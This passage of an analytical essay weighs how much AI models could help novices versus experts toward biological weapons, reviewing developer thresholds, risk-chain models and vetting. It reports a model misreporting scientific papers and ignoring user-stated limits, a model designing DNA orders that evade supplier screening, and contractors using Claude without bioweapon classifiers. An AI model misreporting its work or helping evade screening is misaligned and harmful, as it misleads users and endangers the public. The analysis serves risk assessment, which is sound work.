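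Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If a model helps someone in that position, the organisation benefits, and it may have laboratories and money that the user never mentions.

### Lacking one skill or lacking everything

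The Yemen case suggests that a user who lacks only one skill may gain more in practice than a user who lacks everything. As an invented example, suppose a weapon has six independent requirements, one of which is software. An equipped group has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the other five but only a 10 per cent chance of getting the software right. A beginner has a 10 per cent chance of meeting each of the six. A model raises the chance of meeting any requirement it helps with to 60 per cent.

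| User | Success without the model | Success with the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped group, helped with software | 5.9% | 35.4% | 6 | 29.5 points |
| Beginner, helped with software | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 6 | 0.0005 points |
| Beginner, helped with three requirements | 0.0001% | 0.0216% | 216 | 0.02 points |

A beginner who gets help with three requirements has by far the largest relative uplift, but the equipped group's absolute uplift is more than a thousand times the beginner's. Aum Shinrikyo falls between the two because it had money and buildings but was weak at several stages.

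The actual cases are consistent with this pattern, but they don't test it. If success means a working weapon, the group in Yemen has had no measured uplift, because its only reported test failed. Without Claude, it might have hired programmers, used another model or copied an existing design. The biological cases provide even weaker support, because it isn't clear that those scientists lacked any skill their project needed.

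As with the hacking cases, Anthropic chose notable examples, and a project that reaches a launch site is more notable than one that never goes beyond a conversation with the model. Well-equipped users would therefore dominate the collection even if the model had helped everyone equally. Anthropic also observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated. Its safeguards probably stop many of them early, which may partly explain the lack of beginners among the cases.

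A fairer test would start from a random sample of all the accounts that Anthropic flags for weapons work, including those that made no progress. Investigators would record what each user had at the start before checking how far the project went. They would still need a comparison without the model, which could come from a trial with a harmless engineering project. Some teams would lack only a programmer, and others would also lack parts and a workshop. If a model helps more when users already have the other things they need, access to it should add more finished devices among the teams that lack only a programmer.

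Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. When the company described an earlier hacking campaign in November 2025, the security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that it had published no technical data others could use to investigate. The September report does include such data for several hacking cases, but for the biological cases it names no institutions that outsiders could ask. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a user of the social network X who dismissed the report as more claims that "cannot be verified". The company also has a commercial interest in how the public sees its models. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* notes that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. However, the company also admits things in the report that reflect poorly on it, such as how quickly a banned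 operator returned.

The Yemen case may eventually be easier to check than the biological ones. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and other investigators have usually uncovered weapons programmes by studying public sources and recovered hardware. If investigators recovered one of the group's flight computers, they could use its software to confirm part of the story, but not to determine how far the group would have got without Claude.

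## Whether novices or experts add more to the total risk

An equipped group like the one in Yemen may gain more from a model than a beginner does, but there are far more beginners, so the help a model gives beginners may add more to the total risk. The comparison also depends on how many people of each kind want to do harm and how much damage each person could cause.

For each group of users, the expected harm is

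*H* = *n* × *t* × *s* × *D*

where *n* is the number of people with intent, *t* is the chance that one of them tries, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the average damage from a success. If a model changes only *s*, the harm it adds is *n* × *t* × *D* multiplied by the absolute uplift. But it could also raise *t*, because people are more likely to try something that looks feasible, or *D*.

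### The argument from numbers

In a 2026 online debate about the laboratory trial with novices, one commenter used a deliberately crude calculation to argue for worrying mainly about novices. If one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates. The two groups would add equally to the total risk only if an expert's expected damage (*t* × *s* × *D*) were 1,500 times a novice's.

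The argument is even stronger for uplift. If both groups try equally often and do equal damage, raising every novice's chance of success by one percentage point adds as much harm as raising every expert's by 1,500 points, which is impossible because nobody can gain more than 100. In the earlier worked example, the expert gained 8 points. Novices would add as much total risk as experts if they gained about 0.005 points each, and even the novice without materials gained 2.

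A gain of 0.005 percentage points would produce about one extra success among 19,000 people, so no realistic trial could distinguish it from zero. The difference between a tiny gain and none matters because, if there is a step that no novice can get past, it is irrelevant how many novices try.

The head count also depends on who could plausibly make an attempt. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, starts an epidemic. He counts the people worldwide who could afford the equipment: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others. The last two groups together outnumber the biologists by almost 1,500 to one, as in the commenter's example. But there are only about 130 STEM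 graduates for each biologist, and Righetti thinks these graduates are ten times as likely as the 200 million others to succeed in a laboratory.

### Is intent equally common?

The commenter assumed that experts and novices are equally likely to want mass death. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people with the ability to cause it may be less likely to want it. Somebody who could release a plague, he says, probably has a doctorate, a promising career, self-discipline and a lot to lose. He treats Bruce Ivins, Aum Shinrikyo and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post for years, as rare exceptions. If he is right, the argument from numbers is stronger than the commenter claimed.

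Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that very few experts want to attack and are willing to go through with it. It doesn't show that intent is rarer among experts than among novices, since some novices may want to attack but lack the ability.

Righetti, by contrast, estimates that each year 0.3 in a million people with relevant doctorates would spend at least a month trying to make a virus to cause an epidemic, compared with 0.03 in a million STEM graduates and 0.01 in a million others. He reasons that experts are more aware of the option and more likely to think it worth trying, because they have a better chance of success.

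These rates combine intent with the chance of acting on it, so they don't necessarily contradict Amodei. If people with doctorates were half as likely as STEM graduates to want such an attack, but 20 times as likely to act on that wish, they would still attempt attacks at ten times the rate.

The evidence is thin. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a STEM degree. Graduates make up less than a tenth of the population he counts, so they are heavily over-represented in the database. But the database can't include people who wanted to attack and never started because it looked impossible, and a model might encourage those people. Righetti's estimates also have very wide ranges, from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million for people with doctorates and from 0.003 to 0.3 for graduates.

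Amodei acknowledges some evidence that doesn't fit the idea that attackers are unskilled. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated".

### Skill without patience

Amodei mainly worries that AI will break the link between ability and discipline. Until now, anyone who wanted a virologist's skills had to study for years, which few violent people would do. A model could give those skills to what he calls a "disturbed loner". He adds that AI might also enable experts to cause more destruction.

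Amodei thinks the best objection is that bad actors may not use this ability. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months, even with a model's help, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. Amodei considers this a flimsy protection, because motives can change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have spent a long time preparing, and one successful attack could be catastrophic. But he thinks attacks probably won't happen as soon as they become widely possible.

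Righetti estimates that, among people who would put in at least a month, 32 per cent would last at least three months, 16 per cent at least six months and 8 per cent at least a year. In a survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters, the median respondent put a STEM graduate's chance of making a virus in a working laboratory at 0.8 per cent after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. These figures imply that about 1 per cent of the whole group would succeed, and that more than half of the successes would come from people who last a year.

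If a model doubled the chance of success for people who keep going for a year, the overall success rate would rise to about 1.5 per cent. If it instead let anyone who keeps going for three months do as well as people now do in a year, the rate would rise to about 2.2 per cent. Saving time could therefore add more risk than improving the work of the most persistent people. In Active Site's trial, models saved about six days on cell culture, far less than the nine months saved in this example.

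Amodei's argument currently fits hacking better than biology. An agent that breaks into a practice system in under an hour supplies both the skill and the patience the user would otherwise need. But he worries less about hacking because it is much less likely to kill people.

### People who lack one thing

People with some training far outnumber experts and are much closer to success than complete beginners. A model might add most to the total risk by helping those who lack only one skill or resource.

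Righetti considers a future model that raises STEM graduates' chance of making a virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points and helps with planning. He assumes that it would double the chance for people with doctorates, and that more graduates and others would try because they had a better chance. He puts the chance of overcoming practical obstacles, such as detection, at 65 per cent for people with doctorates and 26 per cent for everyone else. The last column is the product of his central estimates.

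| Group | Attempts per million people a year, before and after | Laboratory success, before and after | Expected attacks per 1,000 years, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant doctorates | 0.3, 0.3 | 20%, 40% | 5.9, 11.7 |
| STEM graduates | 0.03, 0.06 | 1%, 11% | 1.6, 34.3 |
| Others | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.1%, 1% | 0.5, 10.4 |

Before the model is available, people with doctorates account for 74 per cent of expected attacks. Afterwards they account for 21 per cent and STEM graduates for 61 per cent. STEM graduates also contribute about two-thirds of the increase in expected attacks, although the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates rises by twice as many percentage points as theirs.

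This doesn't depend on graduates making more attempts. At their existing rate of attempts, each percentage point that a model added to their laboratory success rate would add about five times as many attacks as a point added to the rate for people with doctorates. A gain of just under 4 points for graduates would add as many attacks as the 20-point gain for people with doctorates.

But the ten-point gain is an assumption. Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates, and the confidence interval for their absolute uplift on the core tasks had an upper limit of 6.9 points. "STEM graduate" also only loosely describes someone who lacks one thing, because it includes programmers who have never worked in a laboratory. The forum post that started the debate expressed more concern about people with some biology training and one particular gap. Nobody knows how many such people there are,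 and no laboratory trial has tested them separately.

Developers also worry about people with some training. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds. By early 2026, Amodei thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide somebody with a STEM degree outside biology through the whole process.

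Righetti's scope also tilts his estimate towards less skilled users. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has more room to raise their chances. His definition excludes state programmes and Aum, which had more than five people working on its weapons. An estimate that included large groups might attribute a bigger share of the risk to experts.

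Different assumptions about damage might also change the result. Righetti assumes that an attack does equal damage whoever carries it out, which is plausible if everyone releases the same virus. In another scenario, a model also helps to identify more dangerous viruses, and he raises the expected deaths from each attack sixfold for all three groups. If only people with doctorates could use that help, they would account for about 61 per cent of expected deaths, instead of 21 per cent. The argument from numbers is therefore more convincing when a model helps people copy a known weapon than when it helps them create a worse one.

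### Do experts gain first?

The forum post's author accepted that more potential attackers are novices than experts, but replied that experts can use each advance first. If developers wait until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have had dangerous help for years. The author added that past attackers were often trained, citing Aum and the anthrax letters.

The record of past attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Past attackers had no language models, so untrained people would rarely have got far enough to appear in it. We can infer something about their ability from their absence, but not how many of them would attack with a model's help.

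A head start would also do little to change the long-run total. In Righetti's scenario, if people with doctorates got their gains two years before everyone else, STEM graduates would catch up with them in cumulative added attacks about five months after getting their own gains. A head start is therefore a better reason to test experts for early warning than to conclude that they contribute more risk.

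That warning is reliable only if experts gain before novices and novices then follow. The existing results don't show a consistent pattern. In customer support, new agents gained a lot while the best agents gained nothing. In OpenAI's 2024 test, biologists gained more than students, but neither gain was clearly significant and the biologists had a less restricted model. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any experts with models, so their results can't show whether experts or novices gain first.

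In hacking, experts' gains from AI might not give early warning of novices' gains, because a model that takes over the whole task can help novices even if experts gained little beforehand. On the easiest attack in RAND's trial, AI raised technical participants' completion rate by only 5 percentage points. A few months later, a coding agent solved every challenge with simple prompts.

There could also be false alarms, because a model that saves a virologist a week of statistics might do nothing for somebody who can't keep cells alive. Conversely, experts who can already make a particular weapon can't show much improvement at making it, even if a model now enables novices to make it too.

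Expertise in biology may not be the best predictor of risk. Scale AI concludes from the study with Zhang and colleagues that risk depends on both what a model can do and how well people work with it. Novices who are unusually good at getting useful answers from models might show what other novices will soon achieve, so researchers could test them alongside biologists.

### What data would settle the argument

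Degree statistics give a reasonable count of experts and graduates, but not of people who lack only one requirement. Researchers could survey students and laboratory staff about which common techniques they can carry out alone and what equipment they can use.

Intent is much harder to measure. Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some specialists he consulted believed that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions. Governments could compare the training of everyone they investigate for planning mass harm, including people who gave up early. Developers could do the same for users who openly state a harmful purpose. Neither record would include people who kept their plans to themselves. Motives change in waves, so past rates may not last.

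A trial could measure patience directly. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, which gave them a reason to keep coming. Researchers could instead pay people a fixed amount whether or not they finish a long, harmless project, let them quit at any time, and see whether those using a language model keep working longer.

To find out who gains first, researchers would need to give novices, partly trained people and experts the same laboratory tasks, with and without a model, and repeat the trial with each new generation of models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends focusing on how models help people rather than mainly on statistical significance. That would be especially useful here because experts' gains can predict novices' gains only if the model helps both groups with the same difficulties.

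The premise about damage is the hardest to test. Righetti asked six specialists and five experienced forecasters to review his model, and the median member of each group thought that the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic depended on the attacker's training. Natural epidemics show how many people a virus can kill, but not whether an expert would choose or release one more effectively than a novice.

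## How developers' risk assessments count skill, money and materials

Before releasing a model, developers usually check whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. They rarely add up the risk from every kind of user. A threshold for biological or chemical weapons typically describes somebody the model might help, so the developer has to make assumptions about that person's skill and resources.

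### The users in the thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 defines two such thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, to create or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team could then design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

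OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background, so a novice here is closer to a science student than to a complete beginner. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human intervention once somebody connects it to the right equipment. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach.

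OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, according to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Because this baseline is fixed, small improvements can't add up unnoticed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes the user by resources instead of skill. A model reaches the threshold if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

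| Threshold | Assumed skill | Assumed money | Assumed materials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Basic technical background | | | Known weapon, obtained and deployed |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Team without a world-leading specialist | "Well-resourced" | | Novel weapon, designed and deployed |
| OpenAI, High | Basic relevant technical background | | | Known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert, or no human at all | | Equipment connected to the model, in the second case | Novel threat, or a threat made without human intervention |
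| Google DeepMind | | "Low to medium resourced" | | Added harm on a severe scale |

Assessors have to imagine the details that developers leave out. CB-1 covers both a STEM graduate who has only a laptop and one who runs a laboratory. In the worked example at the start, two novices with the same skills had absolute uplifts of 0.02 without materials and 0.32 with them. An assessor who pictured the novice without materials could reasonably call the help insignificant, while one who pictured the novice with materials could call it alarming. Even developers that mention resources don't say how much money they mean. Aum Shinrikyo was presumably well-resourced, but it is less obvious whether a university research group would be.

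RAND was more specific in a 2024 study of how attackers might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It described five classes of attacker by people, time and money. The weakest was one person with several days and up to $1,000, and the strongest was about a thousand people with years of preparation and up to $1 billion. Developers could describe the users in their misuse thresholds the same way.

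OpenAI's High threshold for hacking doesn't mention the user. A model reaches it by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Leaving out the user makes sense where an agent does most of the work. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, then announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It rated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

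### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist, and a model can be very helpful without doing that.

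Suppose a well-funded team has a 20 per cent chance of developing a novel weapon if it recruits a world-leading specialist and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. If a model raises the team's chance without the specialist to 4 per cent, the team is four times as likely to succeed. That is significant uplift, but the model would have to raise the chance to close to 20 per cent to count as a substitute for the specialist.

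The definition also leaves out teams that already have the specialist. If the model raised such a team's chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent, the absolute uplift would be ten percentage points, compared with three for the other team. But that gain would not count towards CB-2, because the model replaced nobody. State weapons programmes are the most likely to have such specialists, so a model could add considerable risk by helping them and still remain below the threshold.

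Anthropic found that general microbiologists with the model did surprisingly well in the crop disease exercise, and several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also carried out plans in which it had already detected flaws, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it didn't know whether they would work.

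Another of Anthropic's reasons was that getting a model's best scientific work still takes a lot of skill in science and elicitation. This is a good reason to expect less uplift for a novice working alone, but a weaker reason for staying below CB-2, since a well-resourced team could hire people with those skills.

Anthropic had also changed the definition two weeks earlier, on 26 May. Under the previous wording, as summarised in *CB Threat Models*, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to obtain weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic said the revision would more closely match the threat that concerned it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

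That description is hard to accept because the new definition is stricter. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 states that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but still do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mythos 5 would not necessarily have met the old threshold, which also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new definition is easier to test, though, because researchers can compare specialists with generalists who have a model, whereas nobody has defined how much help is "significant".

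Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains the thresholds, took effect in July. Anthropic defined CB-2 the same way in its June and September system cards.

The decision had a limited effect on the release. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that pass advanced biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model. Two months earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it had judged that this risk would stay low even if it released that model to everyone.

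### The review of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, in its September *System Card* (2026). Three chemistry experts rated the model's help on the same scale of 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median was 3, but it would have been 0 if one of the first two had also given it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

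Anthropic also repeated the crop disease exercise with five pairs. This time the specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. With so few pairs, the change from June could easily be due to chance.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 had the same weaknesses in originality and judgement as Mythos 5, and two more that the company considered disqualifying. The model sometimes misreported the findings of scientific papers. It also produced plans that ignored limits the user had given it, such as a small laboratory or too few staff. Developers rarely take a user's resources into account in this way, but the second weakness would hinder poor users more than the team in CB-2. That team is well resourced and could rent more space or hire more people to carry out a plan that somebody with a single bench could not use.

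The outside reviewers mentioned earlier agreed with the decision but objected that it relied too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts. They asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and to let an independent organisation check its unpublished evidence. SecureBio had already done such a check for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

If experts' ratings differ at random, the average of 12 ratings is twice as precise as the average of three. But all 12 experts could still be wrong about what would work in a laboratory, because they would be rating plans on paper.

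The reviewers also thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model in a test of designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers valued their time at $150 to $250 an hour. The model had a graphics processor and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. A test with a $50 limit may fairly reflect what a hobbyist could get from the model, but the team in CB-2 could spend thousands of times as much.

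Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Its system card includes a second version of the test that partly addresses the objection. In that version, the model had twice as many tokens, 24 hours and the results of eight earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, but all three conditions changed together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger budget. Anthropic also accepts that its automated tests alone are not enough to judge the risk. It is modestly less confident in its assessment because the version its experts used may have had worse judgement than the released model.

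### Adding up the stages of an attack

Thresholds give a yes or no answer about one kind of user. Risk-chain models instead divide an attack into stages, estimate each kind of user's chance of getting through every stage, and add up the results.

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a simple mathematical model of attacks in 2020, in *Who Should We Fear More*. They assumed that an attack has *N* independent steps and that a user's chance of completing each step, *p*, rises with the user's power, which includes skill and resources. Weak users are far more common than powerful ones. The expected number of successes from users at a given level of power is proportional to the number of users at that level multiplied by *p*ᴺ.

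Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack takes many steps, a successful attacker would probably be powerful, even though weak users are much more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak users could quickly become the more likely source of a successful attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 weak users each pass a step 30 per cent of the time, 100 stronger users 60 per cent of the time, and one very powerful user 95 per cent of the time. If an attack has ten steps, the expected number of successes is about 0.06 for the weak users, 0.6 for the stronger ones and 0.6 for the very powerful one. If a model always completes five of the steps for them, the numbers rise to about 24, 8 and 0.8.

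Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step limits users most.

More recent models use estimates of what AI can do. Righetti's 2025 model of lone attackers compares people with doctorates, STEM graduates and everyone else. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of cyberattacks. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how much AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Gupta and colleagues' 2026 framework also works stage by stage, but uses a single budget for each scenario.

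To build such a model, an assessor first defines the types of user. For each type *i*, the assessor estimates the number of attempts *a*, the average damage *D* and the chance of passing each stage *j*, both without the model (*p*) and with it (*q*). If the model doesn't change the number of attempts or the damage, the harm it adds is

Σᵢ *a*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ × (∏ⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ − ∏ⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ)

where ∏ means multiplying over the stages and Σ means adding over the types of user. Each chance has to be the chance for people who have passed the earlier stages, because those people are usually better than average at the later ones too.

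The table gives an invented example for one decade. The know-how column lists the chance without the model first, then the chance with it.

| User | Attempts | Know-how | Materials | Other stages | Expected successes without the model | Expected successes with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone beginner | 100 | 2%, 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Trained person with a laboratory | 5 | 30%, 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.180 | 0.300 |
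| Well-funded team | 0.5 | 50%, 70% | 80% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.056 |

The model adds 0.216 expected successes in total, of which 0.12 come from trained people and 0.08 from beginners. The materials column covers procurement. If the model also raised beginners' chance of getting materials from 5 to 10 per cent, beginners would add 0.18 and become the largest source of added risk. A change of five percentage points in this figure, which nobody has measured, can therefore change which group adds the most risk.

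Developers have only indirect evidence about that figure. Biologists and chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic praised its help with planning purchases and keeping them secret, which the teams in the planning trial did not. Neither group tried to buy anything. One automated test checks whether a model can design DNA orders that get past suppliers' screening and could still work. Mythos 5 managed this for two of ten targets, and Mythos 5.1 for one. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work.

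### How the uncertainty multiplies

Each factor added to a risk-chain model increases the uncertainty of its estimate. Suppose an estimate multiplies five numbers, and the 90 per cent range for each runs from a third of the central value to three times it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the product runs from about a twelfth of the central estimate to 12 times it. If the same expert was too pessimistic about every stage, all five errors could go the same way, and the result could be 243 times too high.

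Some inputs are less certain than that. Righetti's ranges for the number of attempts run from a tenth of his central estimate to ten times it. If one of the five factors were this uncertain, the range for the product would widen to run from about 1/24 of its central estimate to about 24 times it.

Multiplying central estimates also tends to understate expected harm, because an outcome 12 times the central estimate raises the average much more than an outcome one-twelfth of it lowers the average. In the example with five independent factors, the average is about three times the central estimate.

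These risk models are therefore more useful for comparing decisions than for showing that a risk is low. Uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack affects the estimates with and without a safeguard equally, so it largely cancels when an assessor compares the two. It doesn't cancel when the assessor compares beginners with well-funded teams, because the estimated number of attempts could be too high for one group and too low for the other.

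### Do scarce materials justify lighter safeguards?

When materials are harder to get, a model adds less risk, which can seem to justify lighter safeguards, but the total added risk may fall much less than beginners' access to materials does. In the example, suppose stricter controls on suppliers cut beginners' chance of getting materials from 5 to 1 per cent. The successes that the model adds through beginners fall from 0.08 to 0.016. The added risk from the other two groups doesn't change, because the trained people already have a laboratory and the team can pay for one. The total therefore falls by only about 30 per cent.

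Material barriers therefore justify lighter safeguards only when they stop most of the people the model would otherwise help. This may be true of a model that can explain well-known laboratory techniques to beginners but does not help biologists. If a model does help biologists, material barriers are a weak reason to relax its safeguards, because many biologists already work in laboratories. CB-2 assumes a well-resourced team, so an assessor who cited the price of materials to place a model below that threshold would be assessing a different scenario from the one CB-2 describes.

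A developer should avoid counting the same barrier twice. Some people never attempt an attack because they know they couldn't get the materials. If an assessor estimates the number of attempts from past cases, the estimate already partly reflects that barrier.

The opposite approach, ignoring material barriers because they might weaken after release, can lead developers to overestimate beginners' share of the risk. In the example, this means setting everyone's chance of getting materials to 100 per cent. The added successes then rise from 0.216 to 1.82, more than eight times as many, and beginners' share of them rises from 37 to 88 per cent. An assessor who did this would conclude that beginners accounted for nearly all the added risk, and might concentrate on safeguards that do little about trained people.

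Overestimating the risk also harms legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends people to the weaker model. A student or a doctor can get a worse answer because of a safeguard that might have been narrower if the assessor had counted barriers properly.

Barriers can weaken or strengthen, and the new American rules on DNA orders are meant to strengthen one. An assessor can use the best current estimate of a barrier and say what would change it, such as a cheaper benchtop synthesiser or the repeal of a screening law. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can then tighten the safeguards if the barrier weakens.

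### Models that nobody can recall

This solution doesn't work for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't change the copies, ban an account or see what anyone asks. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. If beginners' chance of getting materials rose from 5 to 20 per cent some years after release, the model would add 0.32 successes by beginners per decade instead of 0.08, and the developer couldn't respond by restricting the copies already downloaded.

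Developers of open-weight models therefore have to forecast how easy materials will be to get throughout the time people use the model. If much better open models appear within a year or two, the forecast doesn't need to extend much further, because people will probably use those instead and the old model will add little to what users could achieve without it. The forecast matters most for a model that is well ahead of other open models when it comes out.

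Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" capability level. It also compared the results with those of other open-weight models and found that the release would add only slightly to what people could already download.

The first test is right for a model without dependable safeguards because it accounts for users with the money and skill to retrain the model. The second is a fair measure of what one release adds, but it lacks the fixed baseline that OpenAI uses for its High threshold, so it could miss the combined effect of many releases.

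### Who gets the unrestricted model

When a developer restricts its strongest model to vetted users, access depends on a person's standing. Anthropic relaxes the biological safeguards on Mythos 5.1 only for people and organisations it has approved through its Life Sciences Verification Program. A scientist with a well-known employer will presumably qualify more easily than someone with the same knowledge but no institution.

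People with standing at recognised institutions are also more likely to have a laboratory, a budget and colleagues, and suppliers are less likely to question their orders. Vetting therefore gives the least restricted model to a group that could achieve more with it than the average user. If vetting in the example excluded every beginner and admitted everyone else, it would prevent 0.08 of the 0.216 added successes. The other 0.136 would come from people whose qualifications were genuine. To prevent those, the developer has to judge applicants' intentions or monitor how they use the model.

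Vetting is still reasonable, because nearly all biologists want to do legitimate work and a developer that knows who its users are can investigate them. Anthropic reports that none of the misuse it disrupted up to August 2026 involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But these models had been available for only a few months, and an insider who hides a project's purpose is hard to detect.

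People may also get access through somebody else's standing. In one of Anthropic's biological misuse cases, a platform had given dozens of scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic itself left a more serious gap. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who helped train and test Claude used it without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Outside firms had vetted them, and Anthropic found that many of these firms could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". Somebody with no scientific standing could probably have got this access by taking a job testing the models.

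Anthropic later used another model to search the contractors' messages and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. But an assessment that assumed only vetted scientists could use the model without safeguards would have been wrong for 11 months. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the contractors.

Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe such states are currently prioritising this. Its assessment of the richest users therefore depends largely on a judgement about what they want, which could change faster than their laboratories or budgets.
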